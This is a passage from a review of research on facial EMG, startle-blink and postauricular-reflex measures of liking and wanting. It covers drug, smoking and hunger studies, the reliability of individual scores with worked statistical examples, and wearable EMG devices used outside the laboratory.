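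In each trial, a volunteer was offered a reward, either chocolate-flavoured milk or a gentle stroke on the forearm, and rated how much they wanted it. They then squeezed a hand grip, and squeezing harder improved their chance of getting it. If they missed it, they received the version they liked least. Afterwards they rated how much they liked what they got.

Neither amisulpride nor naltrexone changed the ratings of wanting or liking. Both drugs reduced effort for milk but not for touch. The placebo group squeezed at 80 per cent of their maximum force for milk, compared with 75 per cent in the amisulpride group and 74 per cent in the naltrexone group. The facial results depended on the phase of the trial.

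| Phase | Muscle activity across all groups | Difference between drugs and placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Reward announced, before squeezing | Corrugator lower the more people wanted the reward; zygomaticus higher, but only for milk | Corrugator higher for milk with both drugs |
| Outcome announced, after squeezing | No reliable relation to wanting | None |
| Reward delivered | Both muscles more active for milk than for touch | Zygomaticus possibly less related to liking with naltrexone |
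| Five seconds after delivery | Corrugator lower the more people liked the milk, but not the touch | None |

While people waited for milk, corrugator activity was 8 or 9 per cent higher with either drug than with the placebo. Preparing to squeeze probably does not explain this, because corrugator activity was lower before harder squeezes. Korb and colleagues suggest that people on the drugs looked forward to the milk with less pleasure. But corrugator activity during the wait cannot distinguish liking from wanting, because thinking about a drink one wants can be pleasant.

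The delivery phase is a better test of liking. In the placebo group, zygomaticus activity was higher the more people liked the reward. In the amisulpride group this relation was almost flat, and in the naltrexone group it reversed, so that people smiled less at rewards they liked more. This would match the rat experiments if only the opioid blocker had weakened the smile. The difference between the groups was not significant after correction for multiple tests (p = .09), although Korb and colleagues report that a Bayesian analysis supported it. The naltrexone group also did not differ reliably from the amisulpride group, so the evidence for a specific role of opioids is weak.

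The 400-milligram dose of amisulpride could also have been too low to reveal a dopamine effect on smiling. Small doses increase dopamine signalling and larger ones block it, and 400 milligrams is at the bottom of the blocking range.

Grimaces could also have raised the zygomaticus readings. Korb and colleagues consider this unlikely because they offered only rewards. But the volunteers' average liking score for the least-liked versions was −1.2, so some may have mildly disliked them. A general weakening of the facial muscles is easier to rule out, because *Facial mimicry is not modulated by dopamine D2/3 and opioid receptor antagonism* found that amisulpride and naltrexone did not change how strongly people imitated happy and angry faces.

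Experiments on eating link the corrugator to both liking and wanting. Sato, Minemoto and colleagues (2020), in *Facial EMG Correlates of Subjective Hedonic Responses During Food Consumption*, gave people gels of various flavours and textures and recorded less corrugator activity for the gels that participants liked more, wanted more and found more pleasant. Participants in that study could not chew normally, so Sato, Ikegami and colleagues (2021), in *Brow and Masticatory Muscle Activity Senses Subjective Hedonic Experiences during Food Consumption*, allowed natural chewing. They again found that brow activity was related to enjoyment, as was chewing-muscle activity.

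A relaxed brow might also reflect a judgement that a food is nourishing, since people tend to prefer more nutritious foods. Sato, Yoshikawa and Fushiki (2020), in *Facial EMG Activity Is Associated with Hedonic Experiences but Not Nutritional Values*, tested this with food pictures and found that facial activity was related to how people felt about the food, not to its nutritional value. This result still doesn't separate liking from wanting. Separating them requires something that people want without much liking it, and addiction is the obvious case to study.

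### Blinks in smokers

In an experiment with 54 smokers, pictures of smoking affected the startle blink and the corrugator much as pleasant pictures did, but zygomaticus activity was closer to its level during neutral pictures. The general pattern was the same whether the smokers had just smoked, had abstained overnight, or had abstained and expected to smoke soon. In 18 people who had never smoked, the smoking pictures affected the blink much as unpleasant pictures did, so the smokers' response depended on their history with cigarettes.

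When smokers describe smoking-related pictures as pleasant, as they often do, liking and wanting predict the same result. In *Appetitive responses toward smoking‐related stimuli in abstinence‐motivated, non‐deprived individuals*, Motka, Tan and colleagues (2025) studied 362 smokers who had joined a programme to help them quit, and in whom liking and wanting were therefore more likely to differ. They could smoke freely beforehand and had last smoked about half an hour earlier on average.

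Among the 180 participants with startle data, blinks were about 9 per cent smaller during smoking pictures than during neutral ones. Yet participants rated the smoking pictures as slightly less pleasant (3.9 against 3.6 on a scale from 1 for pleasant to 9 for unpleasant). They also reported much more craving in response to the smoking pictures (4.6 against 2.6 out of 9). In a sorting task, they responded faster when smoking shared a key with negative words than with positive words. Corrugator and zygomaticus activity did not differ reliably between smoking and neutral pictures.

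The blink therefore seemed to follow wanting when wanting and rated pleasantness differed. Similarly, in a 2019 experiment with food pictures, people who reported more craving had smaller blinks, but blink size was unrelated to how pleasant people rated the food.

The smoking result is less decisive than it looks. Smokers rated both the smoking and the neutral pictures on the pleasant side of the scale, only a third of a point apart, so they hardly disliked the smoking pictures. Smokers with stronger craving did not have smaller blinks, as they would if the blink simply measured wanting. They did tend to frown less and smile more at the smoking pictures, but these relations were not significant after correction for multiple tests. The smoking pictures were also more arousing than the neutral ones and may have held attention better, which can reduce the blink regardless of what a person wants.

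A smoker's wish to quit may also change the startle blink. *Neural Responses to Smoking Stimuli Are Influenced by Smokers' Attitudes* describes research in which smoking cues reduced the blink in people unwilling to quit, but seemed to reduce it less in people who badly wanted to quit.

If craving does reduce the blink, a small blink doesn't show whether a person is enjoying something or craving it. Someone who gets little pleasure from smoking and wishes they didn't smoke could have the same blink response while looking at a cigarette as someone happily looking at a photograph of their children.

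### Blinks in hungry people

Hunger often has the opposite effect. In *Food deprivation and emotional reactions to food cues* (2001), Drobes and colleagues assigned students to go without food for 0, 6 or 24 hours and then showed them pictures. Hungry students had larger startle blinks and faster heart rates while looking at food, but responded normally to other emotional pictures. In a second experiment, both hungry people and binge eaters had larger blinks to food pictures than the comparison groups, although they rated the food as more pleasant.

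Ferreira de Sá (2015), in *Reward-related processing of visual food cues*, replicated the effect by testing the same people after they had eaten normally and after they had fasted for 18 hours. Pleasant pictures that did not show food reduced the blink in both sessions, so hunger had not disrupted the reflex in general. The change in the blink during food pictures correlated with the changes in hunger and in motivation to eat.

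Both papers attribute the larger blinks to frustration at seeing food one cannot have. The idea comes from Abram Amsel, who trained rats to run along an alley with food in two boxes. When he took the food out of the first box, the rats ran faster to the second. In people, a picture of pizza might arouse appetite and frustration at the same time. A similar mix of desire and frustration could explain why men's blinks grew while they waited for erotic pictures.

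Studies that varied access to food fit this account. In *Craving and startle modification during in vivo exposure to food cues* (2004), Hawk and colleagues used real food that participants could eat during the study. After 12 hours without food, people prone to food cravings had smaller blinks. Rejeski and colleagues later found that blinks in the presence of food were larger when people had to wait longer to eat it.

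An invented equation shows how craving could change the blink in either direction:

change in blink = craving × (f × delay − c)

Here c is how much craving reduces the blink when the food is within reach, f is how much frustration enlarges it, and delay runs from 0 (available now) to 1 (out of reach). Suppose craving is 1, c is 4 T-score points and f is 10. Food on the table would reduce the blink by 4 points, and a picture of food that the person could not have would enlarge it by 6. At a delay of 0.4 the blink would not change, although the craving was just as strong. The person might like the food equally in all three cases.

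A large blink in a hungry person could still correctly indicate an unpleasant state, because frustration is unpleasant, but it would not show that the person disliked the food. The frustration account fits the smoking experiments less well, because going without cigarettes overnight did not reverse the effect of smoking pictures, and expecting to smoke made no general difference.

The choice of baseline can also decide which result a study reports. In *Startling Sweet Temptations*, Blechert, Naumann and colleagues (2014) tested 29 women who regularly ate chocolate, once after a normal week and once after a week without it. Going without made them want chocolate more, rate it as tastier and feel more frustrated. Blinks between pictures averaged 33.2 microvolts after the week without and 19.7 after the normal week. The researchers subtracted these baselines from blinks during the pictures and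 found a greater relative reduction after the week without chocolate.

That result could have occurred without any change in the response to the pictures themselves. If blinks during pictures had averaged 25 microvolts in both sessions, the subtraction would have given −8.2 after deprivation and +5.3 after the normal week. The reduction was also no stronger for chocolate than for other rich foods, and it was unrelated to the desire to eat or rated tastiness. Blechert and colleagues excluded six women from the main analysis for eating less chocolate after deprivation than after the normal week, which makes the findings harder to apply to chocolate eaters in general.

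### A reflex behind the ear

A smaller startle blink could mean that a person feels less threatened, not that they feel more pleasure. The postauricular reflex may help distinguish the two, because it grows in pleasant states. In this reflex, a muscle behind the ear contracts slightly after a sudden noise, and researchers can record it in the same session as the blink. Benning, Patrick and Lang reported in 2004 that the contraction was larger during pleasant pictures.

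Other laboratories have since found changes in the same direction. *Methods for Evaluating Emotions Evoked by Food Experiences*, a review, cites work by Gable and Harmon-Jones in which pleasant material enlarged the postauricular reflex. It also describes an experiment by Hebert and colleagues in which appetising, neutral and disgusting food pictures affected that reflex and the startle blink in opposite directions.

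The postauricular reflex may register wanting, though. *Implicit and Explicit Motivational Responses to High- and Low-Calorie Food in Women* recorded this reflex and the startle blink in 88 women, some of whom had disordered eating. Startle blinks were smaller for all the food pictures than for neutral ones, but only high-calorie food enlarged the postauricular reflex. The women reported more craving and arousal for high-calorie than for low-calorie food, but did not rate it as more pleasant. Craving or arousal would therefore explain the postauricular result better than liking would. The evidence is indirect, because finding a significant difference from neutral for only one kind of food does not prove that responses to the two kinds differed.

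*Modulation of the post-auricular reflex in response to social and CT-optimal touch* (Hasenack, Keizer and colleagues, 2025) describes the reflex as specifically sensitive to primary rewards, such as food, whose value does not have to be learned. If so, it would be a poor measure of the pleasure people take in a joke or a piece of music. It would add the most information beyond the startle blink in studies of food and sex, where wanting is often strong and hardest to separate from liking.

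### Pleasant moments and satisfaction with life

The liking a person feels for a mouthful of chocolate lasts about as long as the mouthful. Satisfaction with life is a judgement about how one's life is going as a whole, and a person can make it without feeling anything in particular. The women who gave up chocolate for a week rated it as tastier than before but were more frustrated and depressed during the session, so greater liking for one thing can accompany a worse mood even within an hour. The smokers in the quitting programme had presumably decided that their lives would go better without cigarettes, yet pictures of smoking still reduced their startle blinks.

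These experiments compared muscle and reflex activity with people's reactions to single pictures, drinks or touches. They cannot show whether someone whose brow relaxes readily at pleasant things is more satisfied with life a year later. To find out, researchers would have to record many people's responses to ordinary pleasures and then track their life satisfaction over time.

Researchers testing whether these measures predict lasting satisfaction would also have to use the difference between a person's responses to pleasant and neutral material, because standardising each person's responses gives everyone the same average. They would need to interpret a correlation between satisfaction and smiling carefully, because satisfied people may spend more time with friends and smile more for that reason. The difference score could predict lasting satisfaction only if it reflected a stable trait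 and not just the person's responses that day.

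## How reliable individual scores are

A score can describe a person only if measuring that person again would give a similar result. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people, with chance error supplying the rest:

reliability = variance of true scores / variance of observed scores

Nobody can observe true scores, so researchers measure the same people twice and correlate the results. Internal consistency is the agreement between scores from two halves of the same session, usually the odd-numbered and even-numbered trials. Each half has fewer trials than the full session, so its average contains more chance error. Researchers correct for this by converting the correlation between the halves, h, to 2h / (1 + h).

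Temporal stability is the agreement between people's scores in two different sessions. Chance error, real changes in people, and small differences in electrode placement all lower it. A measure of passing mood should therefore be consistent within a session but need not be stable from week to week, while a measure of temperament should be both.

### What subtraction does to reliability

A modulation score is a person's response in an emotional condition minus that person's response in the neutral one. Some people blink hard at any loud noise and others barely blink, and this difference is highly reliable. Subtraction removes most of it and leaves the chance error behind. If the two conditions have equal variances and independent errors, then:

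reliability of the difference = (mean reliability − r) / (1 − r)

Suppose scores in two conditions each have a variance of 1 and a reliability of .95, and their correlation across people, r, is .93. Chance error contributes .05 to the variance in each condition, and these error variances add when one score is subtracted from the other, giving .10. The total variance of the difference is 1 + 1 − 2 × .93 = .14, leaving .04 for real differences between people. The reliability of the difference is therefore .04 / .14, or .29, although both original scores were almost free of error.

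With the same two reliabilities and a correlation of only .50, the difference would have a reliability of .90. Subtraction lowers reliability substantially when people's scores in the two conditions are strongly correlated, as they usually are for the startle blink.

Subtracting one muscle's activity from another's reduces reliability much less. *Temporal dynamics of positive emotion regulation* reported a correlation of −.10 between corrugator and zygomaticus responses. If each response had a reliability of .50, the formula would give (.50 + .10) / 1.10, or about .55, for the difference between them. In the same experiment, resting readings had an average internal consistency of .97 for the corrugator and .87 for the zygomaticus, but these were taken before any picture appeared and don't guarantee that responses to the pictures were reliable.

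### Strong average effects with unreliable scores

An effect can be large and dependable across a group even when individual scores are no use for telling people apart. In the invented example below, unpleasant pictures truly enlarge everyone's blink by 7 microvolts, and chance adds or subtracts 2 microvolts in each half of the session.

| Person | Enlargement on odd trials (µV) | Enlargement on even trials (µV) |
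|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 |
| B | 9 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 9 |
| D | 9 | 9 |

Every person shows the effect in both halves, and the average is 7 microvolts in each. But the correlation between the halves is exactly zero because people's scores differ only by chance, so it would be wrong to conclude that D was more sensitive than A.

Low reliability can therefore mean that the measurements are noisy, that people react alike, or both. It does not mean that the emotional effect is absent.

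### The same people a week apart

*Psychometric properties of startle and corrugator response in NPU, affective picture viewing* (Kaye, Bradford and Curtin, 2016) reports the most thorough test of both measures. The study tested 128 people in Wisconsin twice, about a week apart. At each visit, participants looked at 12 pleasant, 12 neutral and 12 unpleasant pictures for six seconds each, and heard a burst of noise during eight pictures of each kind. The second visit used a new set of pictures matched to the first. Five of the 12 pleasant pictures in each set were erotic, to strengthen startle attenuation.

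In a separate task, participants wore shock electrodes on two fingers while coloured squares appeared on a screen. In some blocks a shock came at the end of every square, and in others it could come at any time. In the remaining blocks the researchers unplugged the wire. They also measured general startle size from nine noises played while participants looked at a plain cross.

The table gives their results for raw scores in microvolts. The d values are calculated from the published t statistics, using the same formula as the earlier comparison of potentiation and attenuation. After exclusions, each row includes between 105 and 120 people.

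| Score | Average over both visits (µV) | d | Internal consistency | Temporal stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General startle size | 79.9 | – | .95 | .89 |
| Startle, unpleasant minus neutral pictures | +7.2 | 0.87 | .14 | .50 |
| Startle, pleasant minus neutral pictures | −2.9 | 0.39 | −.10 | −.01 |
| Corrugator, unpleasant minus neutral pictures | +0.78 | 0.78 | .54 | .56 |
| Corrugator, pleasant minus neutral pictures | +0.02 | 0.03 | .21 | .20 |
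| Startle, predictable shock minus no shock | +36.5 | 1.17 | .81 | .71 |
| Startle, unpredictable shock minus no shock | +24.7 | 1.12 | .64 | .71 |
| Corrugator, predictable shock minus no shock | +0.16 | 0.29 | .45 | .51 |
| Corrugator, unpredictable shock minus no shock | +0.17 | 0.42 | −.18 | .27 |

Unpleasant pictures had a large average effect on both the startle blink and corrugator activity. But a person's startle score on the odd trials barely predicted their score on the even trials a few seconds later. Corrugator scores were considerably more consistent, though Kaye and colleagues call reliability from .50 to .80 "adequate" and only .80 or above "good".

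Responses to pleasant pictures were unreliable on both measures. Pleasant pictures reduced the startle blink by 4.2 microvolts at the first visit, but by only a non-significant 1.6 microvolts at the second. Either score would be of very little use for measuring how readily a person feels pleasure.

#### More stable than consistent

The startle score for unpleasant pictures had much higher stability over a week (.50) than consistency within one session (.14). It is odd for scores from two sessions a week apart to correlate this well when scores from the two halves of a single session barely correlate.

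Kaye and colleagues suggest that a few pictures may explain this. If most pictures produce blinks that differ between people only by chance, but two or three produce strong reactions in some people and not in others, the halves will agree poorly. The total can still be stable if those pictures affect the same people at the second visit. Since participants saw different pictures at the two visits, the explanation requires matched pictures to affect the same people, so that someone who reacted strongly to one mutilated body also reacted strongly to another.

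Some of the gap may also be due to chance. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −.20 to .41 for consistency and from .35 to .63 for stability, so a true value of about .40 would be compatible with both. Either way, the score is too unreliable for a confident judgement about one person.

#### Why threat of shock gave better startle scores

Kaye and colleagues think much of the difference in consistency arises because every trial in a shock block carries the same threat, while one unpleasant picture may show a gun and the next a wound. People also differed more in their reactions to the threat than to the pictures. Judging from the confidence intervals, potentiation scores had a standard deviation of about 33 microvolts for predictable shock and about 10 for unpleasant pictures. Larger differences between people are easier to detect against the random variation in their blinks.

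However, part of the reliability may come from general blink size, which may have little to do with emotion. Suppose a threat enlarges two people's blinks by 40 per cent. If their usual blinks are 50 and 150 microvolts, their raw scores will be 20 and 60 microvolts, and the second person will score higher every time without being more frightened. Standardising each person's blinks largely removes this advantage. When Kaye and colleagues did so, the consistency for predictable shock fell from .81 to .57 and the stability from .71 to .58. Standardised scores may show a larger average effect, however, and Kaye and colleagues call for further comparisons instead of choosing between the two methods.

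The corrugator showed the reverse pattern, responding more strongly to unpleasant pictures than to the threat of shock. The good reliability of startle under threat also doesn't show whether startle measures pleasure reliably, because no condition in the shock task was designed to be pleasant.

### How many more trials would be enough

Averaging more trials reduces chance error. The Spearman-Brown formula estimates how many times longer a test would have to be to reach a target reliability:

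k = target × (1 − current) / [current × (1 − target)]

For a target reliability of .80, the startle score for unpleasant pictures gives .80 × .86 / (.14 × .20), or about 25. The corrugator score gives .80 × .46 / (.54 × .20), or about 3.4.

| | Startle blink | Corrugator |
|---|---|---|
| Trials of each kind in the original session | 8 | 12 |
| Trials of each kind needed for .80 | about 197 | about 41 |
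| Length of the picture task at the original pace | about 7 hours | about 1 hour |

The formula assumes that the extra trials are as informative as the original ones. This is false for the startle blink, because the blink habituates and the effect of the pictures can fade within a single ordinary session. Most of the 197 noises would produce small blinks that hardly depended on the picture.

Spreading the noises over 25 weekly visits would avoid some of this. In the Wisconsin data, overall startle size fell from 87 to 73 microvolts between visits, but the effect of unpleasant pictures did not shrink. A laboratory would still need about 300 different unpleasant pictures and volunteers willing to come back for half a year, during which their reactions might really change. Corrugator recording requires no noise, so an hour of pictures is feasible, though people may tire of looking at injuries.

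These multiples are rough because they are based on imprecise reliability estimates. If the true consistency of the startle score were .41, the top of its confidence interval, about six times as many trials would be enough, but if it were zero, no number of trials would be enough. The same calculation for the corrugator gives a range of two to eight times as many trials.

Startle would need about 8 to 20 times as many trials to reach a consistency of .60, according to the formula Kaye and colleagues use. They report 5 to 13 times, which is the correct range for a target of .50.

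### Why other studies found different values

Kaye and colleagues list earlier estimates of the startle blink's temporal stability, which range from .16 to .55 for unpleasant pictures and from −.06 to .44 for pleasant ones. The earlier estimates for the corrugator's response to unpleasant pictures were higher and closer together, from .61 to .84.

#### Repeated pictures

In *Temporal stability of the emotion-modulated startle response*, Larson, Ruffalo and colleagues (2000) tested whether seeing the same pictures twice lowers stability. They had found very poor stability in an earlier experiment that showed the same pictures again after four weeks. This time, 23 of the 49 people in the final sample saw the same pictures again and 26 saw new ones. They standardised each person's blinks and compared several difference scores.

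| Difference score | Stability with the same pictures | Stability with new pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Unpleasant minus neutral | .21 | .55 |
| Pleasant minus neutral | −.09 | .44 |
| Average of unpleasant and pleasant, minus neutral | .04 | .62 |
| Unpleasant minus pleasant | .22 | .25 |

The people who saw the same pictures again still had larger blinks, on average, during unpleasant pictures than during pleasant ones, but how they compared with one another changed. Familiarity may affect people differently, with some growing used to a picture and others dreading its return.

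The last two rows matter more for a measure of valence. The pleasant and unpleasant pictures were arousing and the neutral ones were not, so the third row compares high with low arousal. The fourth compares unpleasant with pleasant pictures at similar arousal. With new pictures, only the arousal comparison was reliably stable. Larson and colleagues conclude that the stability of the startle scores came from arousal, not valence.

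This finding makes the stability of .50 in the Wisconsin study harder to interpret, because the unpleasant pictures there were also much more arousing than the neutral ones. People may differ consistently in how much any arousing picture changes their blink, and that alone would make the difference between their blinks during unpleasant and neutral pictures stable. But the finding rests on only 26 people. The 95 per cent confidence intervals run from about .31 to .81 for the arousal comparison and from about −.15 to .58 for the valence comparison, so the two could have the same true stability.

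Using new pictures does not guarantee stability either. Kaye and colleagues changed the pictures because of Larson's result, yet their startle scores for pleasant pictures had no stability. Larson and colleagues sounded noises during or just after 18 pictures of each kind, compared with 8 in Kaye's study, which should reduce chance error. Larson's sample was also so small that the true stability could be below .10, although the measured value was .44.

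#### Changes in the average pattern

*Valence-dependent modulation of psychophysiological measures* (Manber, Allen and colleagues, 2000) tested 27 young women twice, two weeks apart. Corrugator and zygomaticus activity followed valence at both visits, although the zygomaticus pattern was somewhat weaker at the second. Startle blinks followed valence in the expected way only at the first visit. At the second, they increased with how arousing the women found the pictures and had a curved relation to valence.

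The pleasant pictures seem to have caused the change. Erotic slides still fitted the expected pattern at the second visit, but slides of exciting action did not. In the Wisconsin study, attenuation weakened after a week even though five of the 12 pleasant pictures were erotic. Erotic pictures may only partly preserve the effect, or the other seven pictures may have diluted it.

Lee, Shackman and colleagues (2009) also found the corrugator more reliable. In *Test-retest reliability of voluntary emotion regulation*, they measured people's responses to negative material, and their attempts to control those responses, in two sessions four weeks apart. The startle blink and the corrugator were similarly sensitive to the emotional material on average, but only the corrugator scores distinguished between people with adequate reliability. Lee and colleagues recommend caution with startle. Because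 participants were also following instructions to regulate their emotions, some of the stability could reflect a lasting skill at following such instructions.

#### Scoring and longer intervals

Hess, Arslan and colleagues (2017), in *Reliability of surface facial electromyography*, estimated reliability in two studies, one of people imitating faces and one of people reacting to pictures. With simple difference scores, only the corrugator had acceptable internal consistency, and temporal stability was low. The longer time between tests may explain why other laboratories found corrugator stabilities of .56 and above. Those laboratories waited between one and four weeks, while Hess and colleagues waited 15 months in one study and 24 in the other.

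Time cannot be the whole explanation, because scoring the same recordings differently gave good stability over the same intervals. These contrast scores describe a pattern across muscles, such as high zygomaticus activity together with low corrugator activity. They also had acceptable internal consistency for smiling faces and pictures of friendly contact. Kaye and colleagues' result for pleasant pictures was less encouraging, plausibly because they did not record the zygomaticus. The two muscles respond nearly independently, so recording both gives more information about a pleasant reaction than recording only the corrugator, which may already be relaxed.

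Contrast scores for negative expressions still had unsatisfactory internal consistency. Hess and colleagues also found that the way they presented the faces affected people's muscles more reliably than the emotion on those faces did. They conclude that many influences besides emotion affect facial reactions and seem to be stable over time. For example, a person who always tenses up slightly in front of a screen could have a stable score for two years that doesn't reflect a stable emotional trait.

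A more recent German experiment suggests that removing and reattaching the electrodes also reduces reliability. In the experiment, 36 adults deliberately made 11 facial expressions, from forehead wrinkling to snarling, in two sessions on one day and two more a fortnight later. The electrodes stayed on between sessions on the same day. For the later sessions, the experimenters used a plastic template with holes to find the original positions. They measured agreement with intraclass correlations, which resemble ordinary correlations.

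| Muscle | Repetitions within one session | Sessions on the same day | Two weeks apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrugator (left, right) | .97, .96 | .68, .80 | .52, .53 |
| Zygomaticus (left, right) | .97, .97 | .78, .82 | .53, .46 |

Part of the drop may also have come from people posing the faces differently after two weeks. Spreading electrodes symmetrically over the whole face gave higher values, mostly between .64 and .74 over the same period. Deliberate expressions are much stronger than the faint responses in picture experiments, so picture responses seem unlikely to be very stable with ordinary electrode placement.

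Across the studies, corrugator activity is clearly the more reliable measure of reactions to unpleasant pictures. Reliability estimates for both measures differ between studies, and most studies had too few people to establish an exact value.

### Comparing conditions across a group

A researcher who only wants to know if one set of pictures is more unpleasant than another can tolerate low reliability in individual scores. Chance errors largely cancel out when scores are averaged across people, and more so as the number of people grows. At the first Wisconsin visit, the effect size for unpleasant pictures was about 0.62 for startle and 0.72 for the corrugator. With effects that large, an experiment would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference with about 23 people using startle, or 18 using the corrugator.

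Testing more people will not produce an effect that is absent on average, as the corrugator's relaxation during pleasant pictures was in the same data. It also will not correct for an unrepresentative set of pictures. If two or three pictures produced most of the startle effect, another laboratory could test thousands of people with different pictures and get a different result.

Testing whether something changes the effect is harder than detecting the effect itself. If a drug halved the effect of unpleasant pictures on the blink and chance variation stayed the same, the difference to detect would be 0.31, and detecting it would take about four times as many people as detecting the original effect. Kaye and colleagues warn that inconsistent responses from trial to trial make such experiments less sensitive and harder to replicate.

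### Ranking people

Deciding whether one person reacts more strongly than another depends directly on reliability. If true scores and errors follow normal curves, the chance that the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen people really has the higher true score is:

chance of the right order = 1/2 + arcsin(√reliability) / π

The angle is in radians. For the affect-modulated startle score, with a reliability of .14, the formula gives 62 per cent, not much better than tossing a coin. It gives 76 per cent for the corrugator, at .54, and 93 per cent for general startle size, at .95. If week-to-week stability, which is .50, is a better guide to the affect-modulated score than internal consistency, that score's figure rises to 75 per cent, about the same as the corrugator's.

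Unreliable scores also hide relationships with other traits. Random error reduces a correlation according to:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Suppose emotional reactivity truly correlates .50 with a personality trait, and a questionnaire measures the trait with a reliability of .80. If reactivity is measured by a startle score with a reliability of .14, the observed correlation would be only about .17, and a researcher would need about 280 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. With a corrugator score, which has a reliability of .54, the correlation would be about .33, and the researcher would need about 70 people for the same chance.

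Larson and colleagues found no significant correlation between their startle scores and questionnaires on people's usual positive and negative feelings. With 49 people and scores this unreliable, the result is very weak evidence about whether a relationship exists.

Twin studies have produced conflicting results, perhaps for the same reason. Larson and colleagues cite preliminary findings from 1997 in which identical twins resembled each other in how emotion changed their blinks and fraternal twins did not, which would suggest a genetic influence. Kaye and colleagues cite a more rigorous study from 2014 that found no sign that these scores were heritable, but found that general startle size was strongly heritable. A modulation score that mostly reflects chance would look unheritable even if genes affected the underlying reaction. General startle size may also reflect muscle size and fat under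 the skin, as Larson and colleagues point out, and twins could share those without sharing a temperament.

### Following one person over time

Judging whether a person has become more or less reactive requires knowing how much the score changes by itself. The Wisconsin results allow a rough estimate, because nobody received treatment between the two visits. The statistical tests comparing the visits imply that individual changes had a standard deviation of about 11 microvolts for the startle score with unpleasant pictures and about 1.1 for the corrugator score. A change would have to be about twice the standard deviation to be unusual.

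| Score | Average effect (µV) | Change that only 5 per cent of untreated people would exceed (µV) |
|---|---|---|
| Startle, unpleasant minus neutral pictures | 7.2 | about 22 |
| Corrugator, unpleasant minus neutral pictures | 0.78 | about 2.1 |
| Startle, unpredictable shock minus no shock | 24.7 | about 38 |

A person's startle response to unpleasant pictures could therefore disappear between two visits, and the change would still be within the normal range. The same is true of the corrugator response, despite its better reliability, and even of startle under threat. Some of the variation came from using different pictures, and some may have been real change in people's reactions, but a researcher with one score from each visit could not separate these from chance.

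If sessions varied independently, a researcher would need about nine sessions before a treatment and nine after it to detect a change in one person as large as the average startle effect. For the corrugator, the researcher would need about eight before and eight after. These estimates are optimistic because responses habituate and the pictures become familiar.

Tracking a person's feelings during a film differs from measuring how reactive that person is, because the researcher compares moments within one recording. The electrodes stay in place and people don't need to be ranked against each other. Low temporal stability is therefore not in itself a problem, since the score should change with the person's feelings. The corrugator suits this purpose better than the blink because it provides a continuous signal, while the blink provides only one reading per noise.

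## Using the measures outside the laboratory

Recording a person's corrugator during a film takes a few minutes, while the person sits quietly. A device that records it for a whole day has to work while the person talks, eats, sweats and turns to look at things. Several research groups have built devices that might do this, but they have tested most of them on people who were watching videos or posing expressions.

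### What daily life adds

Speaking and eating mainly disturb recordings from the zygomaticus. The glasses in *Controlled and Real-Life Investigation of Optical Tracking Sensors in Smart Glasses* detect eating through sensors over the cheeks and temples, because chewing activates the zygomaticus and a jaw muscle near the temple. The same cheek movement would cause errors in a measure of smiling. Electrodes on the cheek also pick up crosstalk from the jaw muscles.

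*Human perception and biosignal-based identification of posed and spontaneous smiles* is more optimistic. The researchers put four dry electrodes on the sides of the face and used independent component analysis to separate the signals from different muscles. They argue that a happy expression produces enough muscle activity to be distinguished from gum-chewing and biting. This may be true of a broad smile, but many facial responses in picture experiments are too faint to see.

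Even a fairly accurate smile detector can record more false smiles than real ones, because people spend much more time talking and eating than smiling. Suppose someone smiles for 20 minutes in a day and talks or eats for four hours without smiling. A detector that catches 90 per cent of the smiling, and mistakes 10 per cent of the talking and eating for smiling, would correctly record 18 minutes of smiling and wrongly record another 24.

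Sweat can loosen an electrode or change its contact with the skin, and movement can pull on it. Better electrodes can solve much of this. *Facial electromyography during exercise using soft electrode array* reports stable recordings from people cycling to exhaustion. Facial activity was stronger near the end, when the cyclists' faces showed the strain, but even a good recording of that strain doesn't show whether a cyclist finds the ride pleasant or unpleasant.

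The lack of a baseline is harder to fix. In a picture experiment, the researcher knows when the picture appears and subtracts the muscle activity recorded just before it. During an ordinary afternoon, the researcher has no such moment to measure from. If someone's corrugator activity rises from 1.6 to 2.1 microvolts between two and three o'clock, the person may feel worse, be working harder or have nudged an electrode. The reading at two o'clock can't serve as a neutral baseline, because nobody knows how the person felt then. To find out, researchers have to interrupt people with questions or rely on their memories.

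### From films to a bowling game

In *Emotional valence sensing using a wearable facial EMG device*, Sato and colleagues tested how much portable equipment reduces the quality of a recording. They built a small recorder that people wear like glasses and that sends data by Bluetooth. It used the same kind of sticky, gelled electrodes as the wired equipment.

In the film experiment, 15 people wore the wired electrodes on one side of the face and the wearable ones on the other. They sat in a soundproof, electrically shielded room and watched five films of about three minutes each. In a second experiment, 23 people wore only the portable device while they played Wii Bowling, a video game played by swinging a controller. They played for ten minutes, then watched a replay and rated how they had felt from moment to moment.

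The table gives the fitted slopes between rated valence and muscle activity. A negative slope means that activity fell as people felt better.

| Experiment | Corrugator | Zygomaticus |
|---|---|---|
| Films, wired electrodes | −0.21 | 0.15 |
| Films, wearable device | −0.17 | 0.15 |
| Bowling, wearable device | −0.03 | 0.03 |

The wearable device did nearly as well as the wired one during films. During bowling, the slopes were in the expected directions but about a fifth as steep. Both were significant on one-tailed tests (p = .046 for the corrugator and .022 for the zygomaticus), but neither remained significant at the 5 per cent level after Sato and colleagues removed outlying readings.

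The researchers suggest that the game produced weaker feelings than the films, which is plausible. Players also had to aim, and people frown when they concentrate. Movement could also have flattened the slopes, because the researchers divided each person's readings by their standard deviation. Any extra activity unrelated to feeling would raise that standard deviation and make a frown of the same strength count for less.

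The bowling experiment had no neutral period, so the researchers left out the baseline correction. One of them also watched videos of the players and removed 6.5 per cent of the data, from moments when people touched the device, shifted it by moving, or muttered. Researchers recording people in everyday life would have no video to check.

Outside the laboratory, there would also be no replay to help people remember what they felt, and memory is imperfect even with one. In a separate test with 15 people, Sato and colleagues compared ratings made during the films with ratings made from memory on a second viewing. The two sets of ratings correlated at .92 for the anger film but only .57 to .59 for the other four.

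The researchers acknowledge that both experiments took place in a laboratory. Their affiliations include two companies, Shimadzu and Prokidai, and Prokidai supplied the electrodes.

The virtual-reality experiment by Gjoreski and colleagues also took place under controlled conditions. The 38 participants watched less than six minutes of video in all, on the screen of a virtual cinema. The experiment's main practical advance was a soft mask inside the headset that held dry electrodes against the face, so nobody had to apply gel or tape. Participants still had to remove make-up and keep their hair out of the way.

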